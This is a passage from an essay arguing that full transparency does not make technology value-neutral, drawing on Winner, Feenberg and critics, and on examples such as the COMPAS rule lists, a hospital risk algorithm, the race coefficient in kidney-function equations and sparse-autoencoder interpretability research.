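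If a historian proved that Moses cared only about cost, Winner could no longer group the bridges with McCormick's moulding machines as designs with a political motive. They would belong with the steps, which nobody meant as a barrier, but their effect on bus passengers would be the same. If the historian also showed that the bridges made no difference to who reached the beach, perhaps because the ban on buses already kept those passengers away, Winner would lose the example altogether. He would still have the harvester and the steps, neither of which depends on a motive. The story of a prejudiced planner has made his essay famous, but it has also encouraged readers to think that the politics of a design consists of a hidden bad motive, and that assumption makes disclosure look like a solution.

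### Is it only the social setting?

An old reply is that the social or economic system around a technology matters, not the technology itself. The same harvester would have done far less damage if small growers had owned harvesters in common, or if the state had found new work for the pickers. Joerges makes a related claim about buildings, arguing that the power of a bridge lies in the rules about who may use it, and only rarely, and in trivial ways, in its shape.

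Winner thinks the reply corrects the naive belief that technology develops by its own logic and then moulds society. He also grants that context matters even for the strictest requirements. A ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but a ship tied up at the dock needs only a caretaker. Taken literally, however, the reply implies that technical objects don't matter at all, and that identifying the powerful people behind a machine explains everything about it. Winner wants the study of technical objects to complement the study of their setting.

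Winner's best evidence comes from cases where the setting stays the same and the design varies. The historian David Noble compared two systems for automating machine tools. Their basic electronic and mechanical parts were similar, but the choice between them seriously affected the balance of power between managers and workers on the same shop floors. A theory based only on the owners and the unions can explain why managers preferred one system, but not why that system served them better.

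The bridges also limit traffic independently of the rules about them. New York bars commercial vehicles from its parkways, but Route Fifty reports that their drivers sometimes stray onto them, and NYC Urbanism mentions a bus full of high-school students that struck a low bridge on the Southern State. If the legislature lifted the ban, a tall bus still wouldn't fit under the bridges. Joerges is right that people with enough authority could rebuild them, but they would also need a great deal of money. And if the social setting did explain everything, publishing a machine's design would do even less, because it wouldn't change the ownership and rules that produced the harm.

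### Before the choices harden

Winner argues that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Once they have bought equipment, invested money and formed habits around it, the original flexibility is soon gone for practical purposes. He compares these early choices to laws and to the founding of a state, because they set a framework that may last for generations. He concludes that people should examine the details of a new machine as carefully as citizens examine legislation.

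That scrutiny requires disclosure. People can't object to a harvester's price or a bridge's clearance unless they know about it, and they can't argue well about it unless they know what else the designers could have built. It therefore matters a good deal when they find out. The suit against the University of California was still under way in 1980, when about 3,400 growers had been out of the tomato business for at least seven years. Winning it might have changed the university's next machine, but it would not have brought those growers back. Moses planned the Southern State in 1925, and Caro's readers learned of the alleged order in 1974. In 2021 the US transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, was still citing the story at a press conference about new infrastructure money.

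People who learn about a design's effects after it is built can still get it changed, as the rebuilding for disabled people shows, but someone then has to pay to undo what an early objection might have prevented. New York has tried height detectors, cameras and electronic signs to stop drivers from hitting its parkway bridges. These warnings can help a bus driver avoid a crash, but the driver still has to find another road to the beach.

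## Feenberg: bias in systems whose rules are open and rational

New York's ban on commercial vehicles on its parkways is a public rule that applies to every bus, regardless of who is riding in it. Someone without a car can read the rule and find nothing insulting in it, but still have no way to use the parkways. Andrew Feenberg, who studied under the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, has built a theory of technology around cases like this, where a system applies the same rules to everyone and still favours one group.

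In *The Rational Critique of Rationality*, Feenberg distinguishes two kinds of bias. Substantive bias is prejudice, which treats some people as inferior for spurious reasons such as their breeding, accent or supposed lack of intelligence. Formal bias exists wherever the structure of a rational system favours a particular social group, even if the people who run it are not prejudiced.

Substantive bias relies on false claims, which critics can refute. Enlightenment critics attacked the old social order by refuting such claims about lower-class men, and later critics did the same for women, slaves and colonised peoples. People can keep a prejudice after critics refute it, but they lose their justification for it. A formally biased system, however, may not rest on any false claim about the people it disadvantages, in which case publishing its rules gives critics nothing to refute.

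### Equal exchange, unequal results

Feenberg took the idea from Karl Marx's analysis of wages. Marx assumed that everybody trades fairly, whereas many socialists of his time agreed with Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that "property is theft", which would make profit a kind of cheating. According to the economic theory of Marx's day, a commodity is worth the labour it takes to produce, so a day's labour is worth as much as the goods that keep the worker fed, housed and fit to return. Suppose those goods take five hours to produce and the working day lasts ten. The employer pays the full five hours' worth, gets ten hours of work and, without stealing anything, keeps the difference, which Marx called surplus value.

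Few economists now accept this theory of value, and Feenberg himself calls the content of the argument questionable. He is interested in its form, because it shows how people who all follow a fair-looking rule can arrive at an unequal result. He traces the bias to the employer's sole right to set the length of the working day. Equal exchange doesn't require this right, and a market society could have arranged things differently. The arrangement was also open. Workers could see their wages and hours, and Marx worked out what followed from them, but a worker who understood Marx's calculation still owed the employer the same ten hours a day.

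Feenberg's more recent example is redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages or insurance in certain districts, named after the red lines on lenders' maps. He says that unprejudiced people can apply such classifications "in all innocence" and still do great harm. Historically, redlining was not a pure case of formal bias, since the Americans who graded neighbourhoods in the 1930s often treated Black residents as a hazard in themselves. For a pure case, suppose a bank finds that 8 per cent of borrowers in one district default, against 3 per cent elsewhere, and announces that it won't lend in any district where the rate is above 5 per cent. The figures are correct, the rule covers every district, and the loan officer may wish the applicants well, but a reliable applicant in the high-default district still can't get a mortgage. If decades of refusals helped to make the district poor, the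 rule will help to keep it poor, and the bank's future records will seem to justify the rule.

In *Technical politics*, a book-length study of Feenberg, Kirkpatrick (2020) names three features that make modern rules look neutral. Anyone can find out what the rules are, they apply to everyone regardless of status, and officials enforce them without asking whether they serve their purpose. These features were an achievement, since in Britain before the 1820s a local lord or bishop could often vary a punishment almost at will. Immanuel Kant made publicity a test of legitimacy, holding that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. The bank's rule may well pass this test, since the bank has already announced it. Openness can therefore protect people from arbitrary power and also make formal bias harder to recognise.

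### Several designs that work

Feenberg argues that technology can be biased too, even though engineers' calculations and tests make it seem less open to bias than markets or lending rules. Those calculations usually leave more than one workable design. In his reply to Gerald Doppelt's critical essay, *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, he gives the example of two production systems, one that uses workers' skills and one that eliminates them. Both might be highly efficient. Efficiency then can't settle the choice, so whoever has the power to choose makes it. The two machine-tool systems that David Noble compared are a real example.

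Feenberg calls the rule that settles such choices a *technical code*. It turns a social interest into a technically sound solution. On his account, the resulting machine can still work well. A factory that eliminates skilled work, for example, gives managers more control and may also run very well.

His most detailed example is the refrigerator. Engineers build it from electric circuits, motors, insulation and a special gas. The simplest elements of these parts have little social content, since insulation slows heat the same way in any country. But someone who understood every part would still not know how big to make the refrigerator, because that depends on the size of families and how they shop. People who drive to the shops once a week need a larger one than people who walk there every day. In his short essay *On Guns and other Devices*, Feenberg adds that small refrigerators are common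 in European cities partly because so many people there live alone. The technical code in this case connects the refrigerator's size in cubic feet to an idea of what a household is.

Feenberg calls the two sides of this process primary and secondary instrumentalization. Primary instrumentalization takes something out of its surroundings and strips it down to its useful properties, as when loggers fell a tree and remove its branches and bark. Secondary instrumentalization fits the result to other devices, to laws and to people's customs and tastes. For instance, builders need boards of a certain width and thickness. The two are aspects of one process rather than successive stages, because the builders' requirements already influence which trees the loggers cut. Many readers took "primary" to mean "first", so in 2017 Feenberg renamed the two sides causal and cultural functionalization.

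A wiring diagram belongs mostly to the primary side, so a manufacturer could publish every diagram it has without explaining why the refrigerator is the size it is. Regulations sometimes state a technical code outright, but often the code exists only in engineers' training and habits. A disclosure will then fail Nyrup's requirement of explicitness, because nobody at the firm has put the code into words. Feenberg still thinks outsiders can recover it, and in *Critical Constructivism* he compares this to working out how tall people used to be from surviving chairs and tables. A reader of the kind he has in mind would compare the clearance on an overpass, in which Pitt saw only a number, with the height of a bus.

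### Two questions, four positions

Feenberg classifies theories of technology by asking whether they treat technology as neutral or value-laden, and whether they think humans control its development.

| | Humans control its development | It develops by its own logic |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Instrumentalism | Determinism |
| **Technology is value-laden** | Critical theory | Substantivism |

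Instrumentalists regard technologies as tools that stand ready for whatever purposes their users have. Feenberg, in *Critical Theory of Technology*, calls this the most widely accepted view. Determinists agree that technology is neutral but think that it advances along a fixed path to which societies have to adapt. Substantivists such as Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger hold that technology imposes a culture of its own, in which everything becomes an object of control. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with substantive bias.)

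Feenberg takes the substantivists' worry seriously. He argues that an instrumentalist who describes fast food as a nourishing meal with less trouble than a family dinner has already assumed that eating is about taking in calories and that the ritual of the shared meal is secondary. But he thinks that instrumentalists and substantivists both leave people able only to accept technology or reject it. If tools are neutral, their design is not a political question, and if technology always brings the same destructive culture, people can only retreat from it. His own position, critical theory, is that designs carry values and that people can choose different designs.

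Capitalist and communist factories developed similar hierarchies, which gives determinists good evidence against Feenberg. Feenberg replies that the Soviet Union adopted Western machines and management methods, along with the social choices built into them. He traces the Western hierarchies to employers who needed to get work out of people with no stake in the firm, and who did it by replacing craft skill with machinery that set the pace.

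The claim that complete transparency makes a system neutral is a conditional form of instrumentalism. Disclosure would achieve little if the determinists or substantivists were right, since nobody could change the course of technology by learning about it. Disclosure matters far more on Feenberg's view, because people who learn how a design favours others can try to change the design.

### What happens when people contest a design

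In early trials of AIDS drugs, researchers admitted no more patients than the statistics required, gave some of them placebos, and turned away people who had already been in a trial. They also used consent procedures to protect patients from deception and false hope. The third step of the transparency argument implies that a patient who understood all this and signed up had adopted the researchers' choices as their own. But many patients found the rules inhumanly restrictive. They cooperated inconsistently and eventually forced the researchers to change the design.

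The new trials were not neutral either. They gave more weight to caring for dying patients, which Feenberg accepts can conflict with testing drugs as efficiently as possible. Knowing the rules had helped patients object, and their objections replaced one balance of values with another.

The same thing happened to the refrigerator after scientists discovered that the standard refrigerant gas was damaging the ozone layer. Environmentalists voiced public fears of skin cancer, governments wrote regulations, and engineers turned the regulations into technical procedures. Protecting the ozone layer became part of the technical code, though hardly anyone thinks of it when buying a refrigerator. Feenberg calls this forgetting a "technological unconscious". Safety standards for car tyres likewise embody the value of human life, and people notice this only when a manufacturer violates them. So a value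 in a design can go unnoticed because the public won the argument for it long ago, even if nobody concealed it.

Experts and laypeople also have to exchange information in terms that both can use. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist's tests found lead in it. For the purposes of the test, lead was an element with a certain atomic weight, but the residents saw it as a threat to their children's brains and a symptom of racial discrimination. Feenberg thinks that shared concepts such as health let the two sides turn a complaint into a specification that engineers can meet.

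None of this happens automatically when a company publishes its designs. Feenberg uses the term *operational autonomy* for managers' freedom to run an organisation without regard to the views of its workers or neighbours. Managers can disclose exactly what their factory puts into a river and keep putting it there, unless a regulator, a court or a boycott limits that freedom.

### Whose interests should win?

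Doppelt agrees that technical designs could be different, but objects that Feenberg has no standard for deciding which interests those designs ought to serve. Suppose some office workers win safer or more pleasant equipment, and other workers, whom nobody consulted, lose their jobs as a result. One group has gained power over technology, but it isn't obvious that technology has become more democratic.

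Doppelt compares two of Feenberg's examples. French users turned Minitel, a national computer network meant for distributing information, into a way to message one another. Doppelt sees this as customers getting a more marketable product. Disabled people who won ramps gained the same access to public life as other citizens, and he thinks the change would have been democratic even if someone else had won it for them. He concludes that Feenberg relies on an ideal of equality that his theory doesn't contain.

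Doppelt's other objection is that factory owners can admit that the machinery favours them and reply that it is their property. They don't have to hide the bias or pretend the machinery is neutral to make this defence, so exposing the bias doesn't answer it. The workers need to argue that their rights outweigh the owners' property rights.

Feenberg replies that he does have a standard, drawn from a humanistic tradition that values the development of human capacities. Democratic revolutions, universal education and the struggles against caste and race distinctions meet this standard, and racist movements clearly fail it. On property, he says that owners rarely rely on their rights alone once public health or safety is at stake. They usually add that their freedom serves efficiency, and his theory attacks that claim. He also defends valuing people's power to intervene, because organisations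 run by experts deny that power to majorities as well as minorities.

This answers the charge that he has no standard, but it helps much less with the office workers' dispute. Those who want better equipment and those who would lose their jobs can both appeal to the development of their capacities, and Feenberg admits that applying his standard takes judgment. Complete disclosure wouldn't settle the dispute either, because even if it established who gains and who loses, the workers would still disagree about whose loss matters more.

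### Must the designer be unprejudiced?

Kirkpatrick thinks Feenberg defines formal bias too narrowly. As he reads Feenberg, bias is formal only if the designers have a neutral aim, such as efficiency, and the result increases the operational autonomy of a privileged group. Feenberg sees little room for substantive bias in technology because he thinks prejudice would interfere with technical reasoning and produce inefficient machines.

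Kirkpatrick offers counterexamples. Cynthia Cockburn's study of the printing trade describes machinery that unions and managers agreed to keep unnecessarily heavy. Women were not allowed to work with machines above a certain weight, so the better-paid jobs went to men. A more recent case is the Mosquito, a device that emits an unpleasant sound so high-pitched that only people under about 18 can hear it. British property owners have used it to drive away groups of young people, and its purpose is no secret to the people it targets.

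Feenberg could say that the Mosquito increases a shopkeeper's autonomy by giving them control over the pavement outside. Kirkpatrick finds this strained and says that the device mainly reduces the freedom of the young, an effect he calls "operational heteronomy". The shopkeeper's gain seems real, but Kirkpatrick is right that a critic shouldn't have to identify who benefits before counting the harm.

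Kirkpatrick also questions a distinction that Feenberg drew in 2010 between two forms of formal bias. *Constitutive* bias is built into a design and is present wherever the design is used, as with a production line that strips workers of their skills. *Implementation* bias appears only when people put a design into a particular setting. Kirkpatrick points out that only the designer's intention separates constitutive bias from substantive bias, and that intentions are often mixed. McCormick, for example, may have both wanted cheaper castings and feared the moulders' union.

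Kirkpatrick's remedy is an ethics for designers, modelled on Jürgen Habermas's principle that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in discussion. Some devices would fail outright, such as the Mosquito and the flechette shell, which scatters metal darts that can take days to kill their victims. Feenberg has generally resisted containing technology in this way. He would rather redesign technology than oppose it, and he doubts that anyone can say in advance which parts of life need protection.

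*Critical Constructivism* answers recurring criticisms without discussing the critics by name, and two of its arguments apply to Kirkpatrick. Feenberg rejects focusing only on designers' ethics, because engineers in private firms work to criteria their employers set. He also considers the objection that many modern workplaces no longer depend on deskilling workers. Kirkpatrick raises this objection by pointing to firms that expect employees to manage themselves. Feenberg answers that his theory concerns the overall concentration of power in management, not just the assembly line.

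The point about employers is good, because a firm can replace an engineer who refuses to design a Mosquito. But neither argument fixes the definition of formal bias. The simplest fix is to drop the condition about intentions and use Nyrup's test instead. The heavy printing machines, McCormick's machines and the Mosquito would then all count as value-laden, and motives would matter only for deciding how much to blame the makers.

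### Platforms and predictive models

Feenberg's recent examples from computing are mostly about the internet. He argues that a few large corporations gained control of it and then kept introducing new ways to collect personal data and target advertisements. Privacy advocates want to return to a more decentralised network. Publishing the targeting software would not decentralise it, because the same companies would still decide what to build next.

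Researchers who study bias in AI often use the word more narrowly than Feenberg does. The review *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) distinguishes a technical conception of bias, as a persistent departure from accuracy in a system's output, from a sociotechnical conception that also includes the social setting. According to the review, much of the technical literature treats bias as a property of the algorithm or the data and overlooks how bias varies with where people use the system.

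Formal bias is a good reason to look beyond the technical conception. Suppose the bank replaces its 5 per cent rule with a model whose estimates of each applicant's risk match what borrowers go on to do. On the technical conception, the model is unbiased. It would also be fairer to reliable applicants from streets the old rule excluded, who could now get a mortgage. But people who had less money because of earlier refusals would still be riskier borrowers, and the bank would still turn them away.

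## How choices of representation carry values

A bank's model estimates the risk of missed payments because someone at the bank chose to predict that. Another team might have used the same records to build a model that predicts who would repay at a lower interest rate. A system's representation of its subject consists of decisions like this about what to predict, which categories and features to use, and how to measure them. These decisions are easy to mistake for plain description, and a developer can publish all of them without changing any.

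### From a goal to a formula

An employer that wants software to find "good" applicants has to define "good" in terms of something it can measure. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) calls this problem formulation. In the paper's example, the employer wants personable salespeople but can't say exactly what counts as personable or how to measure it, so it settles for sales figures, which it already records. Sales become the *target variable*, the quantity the system learns to predict, and a *proxy*, a stand-in for the quality the employer cares about.

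If the employer publishes this definition, an applicant who is good at calming angry customers but sells an average amount can find out why she ranked low. She will still rank low until the employer chooses another target.

A target can also put a group at a disadvantage. The quality being predicted may be less common in that group, the available data may predict it less well for its members, or the records may measure it less accurately. Inaccurate records are especially hard to notice. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a model that uses arrests as a proxy for crime will learn that pattern. Its developers will probably test it on more arrest records, so the accuracy they publish will look fine.

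Sometimes the target is objectionable and well known. Many American universities predict how much of a discount each applicant would need to enrol. Passi and Barocas quote a journalist who calculated in a 2005 magazine article that a university can split one needy student's $20,000 scholarship among four wealthier students, who pay the rest of their fees and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. Universities throughout the country were still using such strategies fourteen years later, when Passi and Barocas wrote.

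After choosing sales as the target, the employer still has to decide whether to predict an amount or a category such as "top seller". *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes research on a similar choice in selecting taxpayers for audit. A model can predict how many dollars a person has misreported, or whether the amount exceeds a threshold. Both are sensible ways to look for unpaid tax, but they select very different people.

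Developers also choose which facts about a person to use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows why adding information can make a model worse when its target is a proxy for what developers care about. Suppose people commit crimes at about the same rate in every district, but police patrol some districts much more heavily. A person's address then helps to predict arrest but is nearly useless for predicting crime. If the model is trained to predict arrest as a proxy for crime, adding the address improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

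The employer also has sales figures only for people it hired. If past managers rarely hired anyone over fifty, the model has little evidence about older applicants. Medicine has the same problem. According to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, the studies behind the common equations for kidney function typically left out cancer patients, and one recent European equation was developed in a group with no Black patients. Disclosing these gaps gives a doctor a reason to be careful, but it doesn't supply the missing measurements.

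Finally, somebody has to define success for the model. An employer that hires ten of 500 applicants needs a model that is right about the strongest ones. A model with a small average error over all 500 may still be poor at picking those ten.

Passi and Barocas also watched a team make such choices. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at an American company whose subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. The managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. They first defined a good lead as someone a dealer could finance, and planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend, judging by dealers' past decisions. Few dealers shared those decisions, so the team switched to credit scores. It redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500, because market research and business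 lore suggested that such a score greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan. CarCorp had approximate scores for only about a tenth of its leads, the team couldn't predict the rest well, and the company halted the project.

Under the matching plan, nearly everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the credit-score plan, people below 500 might never have reached one. Passi and Barocas don't think this settles which plan was better, because matching would also have repeated any bias in the dealers' earlier decisions, while the cut-off might have introduced dealers to people they used to overlook. The team never debated this, but argued about missing data and the price of buying more. An honest record of their reasons would have covered only data and cost, and readers would have had to work out the consequences for borrowers themselves.

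### Four lines for predicting a new charge

A defender of transparency could reply that these systems are messy and that a simpler one would leave no room for hidden values. One of the simplest comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. They wanted to know whether a readable model could match COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend and requires answers to more than 130 questions. They used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, to whom COMPAS had given scores in 2013 and 2014. This is one of the lists their algorithm found, where "priors" means previous convictions:

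| Rule | A person to whom it applies |
|---|---|
| `if (age = 18 - 20) and (sex = male) then predict yes` | A man of 19 with no convictions |
| `else if (age = 21 - 23) and (priors = 2 - 3) then predict yes` | A woman of 22 with two convictions |
| `else if (priors > 3) then predict yes` | A man of 50 with four convictions |
| `else predict no` | A woman of 19 with three convictions |

A reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits. Lists like this one were right about 66.5 per cent of the time on people outside the training data, compared with about 66.0 per cent for COMPAS and about 54 per cent for predicting "no" for everybody.

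Nothing in the list is hidden, but "yes" means that prosecutors will charge the person with a new crime within two years. Someone who commits a crime and is never caught counts as a "no", and an innocent person who is falsely charged counts as a "yes". The developers could have counted only convictions, or only violent crimes. Either choice might have changed the predictions for people whose new charges tend to be minor or end in acquittal.

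Previous convictions also depend on policing, since people under heavier surveillance accumulate convictions more easily. Black defendants in these records had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. The list doesn't mention race, but among people who stayed out of trouble, it wrongly flagged Black people much more often than white people, as did COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues suggest that differences in age and criminal history may explain the pattern in both.

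The age limits also affect who gets a "yes". For a man with no convictions, the list predicts "yes" the day before his twenty-first birthday and "no" the day after. The original records had one category for everyone under 25, which the researchers divided into narrower bands. They then ran the algorithm ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the records for testing. In about seven of the runs, the list predicted "no" for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three convictions, and in the rest it predicted "yes". The prediction for a 24-year-old with two convictions therefore depended on which tenth the researchers had set aside.

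When the researchers left out sex and allowed only age and convictions, the algorithm found a list whose accuracy was also comparable to that of COMPAS. The list flags anyone with more than three convictions and anyone under 25 with two or three, so the 19-year-old man with no convictions gets a "no" and the 19-year-old woman with three convictions gets a "yes".

The algorithm's measure of success also keeps the list short. It adds up the share of wrong predictions and a penalty for each line:

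*score = share of wrong predictions + 0.005 × number of lines before the last*

The algorithm chooses the list with the lowest score. With about 6,200 people in the training records, a new line has to prevent roughly 31 mistakes to offset the penalty for adding it. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of the people in the records, about 20, were Native American. The chosen list could not contain a line that applied only to them, even if that line would have corrected the prediction for every one. (When the researchers did let the algorithm use race, they put this group in a category called "Other".) A smaller penalty would allow longer lists and lines for smaller groups, but the lists would be harder to read. So in this case the wish for a model that people can understand affects whose circumstances the model can take into account.

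Angelino and colleagues warn that the lists are unsuitable for making policy, partly because they ignore the costs of different errors. They also say that people can debate a model's fairness much more easily when they can read it. Nobody could have questioned the line about young men, for example, without seeing it. But a judge who relied on the list would still be relying on all these choices, however clearly they were shown.

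### Health spending as a stand-in for need

The rule list was a demonstration, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that American hospitals and insurers were using to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The researchers had the system's inputs, its predictions, the quantity it was built to predict and data on the patients' later health, a combination outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

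The system gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

The developers had left race out of the inputs. The disparity came from the target, the patient's medical spending in the following year. The system predicted spending about equally well for both groups. But Black patients with a given number of chronic conditions cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number, probably because of obstacles such as transport and work, and because of mistrust or poor treatment by doctors. Because the system treated low spending as a sign of good health, it underestimated the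 needs of patients who couldn't get to a clinic.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is a simulation with perfect knowledge of everyone's health, so it gives an upper limit rather than a forecast. A more realistic test was to train new models on the same kind of data with different targets:

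| Target variable | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all spending in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Choosing chronic conditions instead of total spending nearly doubled the Black share.

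The use of spending as the target was openly known within the industry. A professional society of actuaries had compared the ten most widely used systems, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. But people lacked a measurement of how that target affected patients, which the researchers could make only because they had detailed access. Doctors could overrule the scores but corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn people at random from within each level of risk.

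The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced spending with a mixture of predicted health and predicted spending, keeping the same inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They agreed to continue the work, aiming to include the improvements in a later version.

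Researchers have since tried to find such problems sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool that compares possible targets. The tool needed data from only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table. People still have to think of the alternative targets and collect data on them.

### A race coefficient that everyone could read

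The kidney equation is an even better test of disclosure, because its disputed element was published from the start. Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The standard equation, published in 2009, also used age, sex and race. If the patient was Black, it multiplied the result by 1.159, which raised the estimate by about 16 per cent and made the kidneys look healthier. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains that earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR.

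For a 50-year-old white man with a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives a GFR of 18.6. For a Black man of the same age with the same creatinine level, it gives 21.5. In the United States, patients could begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR was 20 or lower, so the white man could start waiting, but the Black man could not until his kidney function got worse.

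All of this was public. Laboratories commonly reported two results, one for Black patients and one for everybody else, and any doctor could check the multiplication. This openness helped critics name the exact number they wanted to remove, but the number stayed in use for twelve years. In July 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force, which spent ten months comparing alternatives. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force recommended that every laboratory in the country immediately adopt a new equation without race. The new equation gives both men in the example a GFR of 19.7.

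PracticeUpdate, a medical news service, cites a projection that removing the coefficient would make 14,000 Black patients newly eligible for transplants and 60,000 for referral to a specialist. To make up for past delays, American hospitals also had to look, from January 2023, for Black patients already on the waiting list who would have qualified sooner without the coefficient. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had received earlier starting dates, by an average of two years.

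The replacement also involved value judgments. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the estimates with direct measurements. The old equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in other patients. The new creatinine equation underestimates it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in other patients. Black patients are now more likely to be referred early for a transplant, and may also get lower doses of drugs whose dosing depends on kidney function. Other patients may wait longer for a diagnosis. According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, European laboratory specialists instead kept the 2009 equation but stopped reporting separate values for Black patients.

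### Explanations involve choices too

Someone might accept all this about how a system is made and still hope for a neutral account of the finished product. On this view, a model's purposes may be debatable, but what it does is a matter of fact that people can come to know completely.

The first three lines of the rule list all predict "yes", so changing their order never changes a prediction, but it can change the explanation. In the published order, a 19-year-old man with five convictions gets a "yes" because of his age and sex. With the third line first, he gets a "yes" because of his convictions. Both lists describe the same model, but the man might respond to the first explanation by complaining of sex discrimination and to the second by asking a court to check his record.

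Large neural networks make this problem much harder. A network processes a sentence by computing thousands of numbers, most of which mean nothing to a person individually. Researchers therefore look for *features*, combinations of numbers that correspond to something people can name, such as a language or a city. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of features and represents each state of the first network as a sum of a few of them.

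In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether sparse autoencoders learn the same features each time they are trained. They trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random numbers training started from. In one experiment on a model with eight billion parameters, each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features, and only 30 per cent of them were shared. The overlap depended on the type of autoencoder, and an older type was more consistent.

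The size of the list of features also matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues broke some features down further, splitting one for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that researchers should choose a size that suits their task, because sparse autoencoders don't reveal one basic set of parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search thoroughly and found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that one part could have several interpretations.

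Explanations are still not arbitrary, because researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes as they expected, and many proposed explanations fail such tests. The parameters also stay the same whichever list of features a researcher prefers. But "fully known" can mean two things. It can mean that people know every parameter and can reproduce every output, and there is one correct answer about each. It can also mean that people know what the parts of the network represent, a question that may have several good answers and no complete list that everybody must accept.

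The definition of complete transparency requires understanding, so publishing the parameters is not enough. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lending model responds to ethnicity. One set of features might include a single feature that clearly tracks ethnicity. Another might spread the same information over surname, language and postcode, and an auditor in a hurry might pass the model. The people responsible for full disclosure would be making a value-laden decision when they chose between the two sets.

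### Which choices accuracy can settle

One could object that some representations are better than others. A map that puts a river in the wrong place is wrong regardless of anyone's values, so perhaps developers should choose the most accurate model and leave values out of the choice.

A better measurement can sometimes make a painful trade-off much smaller. Inker and colleagues also developed an equation that combines creatinine with cystatin C, a blood protein less affected by the things that distort creatinine. It leaves out race, is more accurate than either of their race-free equations with a single marker, and has smaller differences between Black and non-Black participants. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which pools results from several studies, found that equations with both markers overestimated filtration rate by an average of 1.8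 units in both groups, though the estimate for Black participants is quite uncertain. Even so, the American task force told laboratories to adopt the less accurate creatinine equation at once, after also considering whether they could get the tests and what the change would mean for patients.

If the original health system was meant to find the sickest patients, it was also inaccurate. Spending was a poor measure of illness, and the developers could have discovered this without taking any position on racial justice. Some complaints about values are really about mistakes, and then disclosure may lead directly to a correction.

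But developers can compare accuracy only after they have decided what the model should predict. In the table of health targets, each model does best on its own measure. The one trained on spending is best at finding expensive patients, and the one trained on chronic conditions is best at finding patients with many conditions. A hospital that mainly wants to save money has a reason to prefer the model for avoidable spending. It could defend any of the three models as a way of finding people who would benefit from extra care, because nobody had measured that benefit directly. CarCorp's managers were in a worse position, because lead quality had no fixed meaning until they defined it.

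When the records are biased, accuracy can be a misleading measure. In the example of addresses and arrests, the more accurate model is worse at finding people who commit crimes. People can also disagree about who should bear the errors, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. The two creatinine equations err in opposite directions for Black patients, so someone who cares most about early transplants may prefer a different equation from someone who cares most about full drug doses.

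Often the options are also about equally accurate. Angelino and colleagues compared their method with eight other learning algorithms and COMPAS on the Florida records, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Their list that used sex as an input and their list that didn't performed about equally well. A county choosing between them could read both in under a minute, but would still have to decide whether being a 19-year-old man is enough to get a "yes".

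## Can disclosure leave the value judgments to the user?

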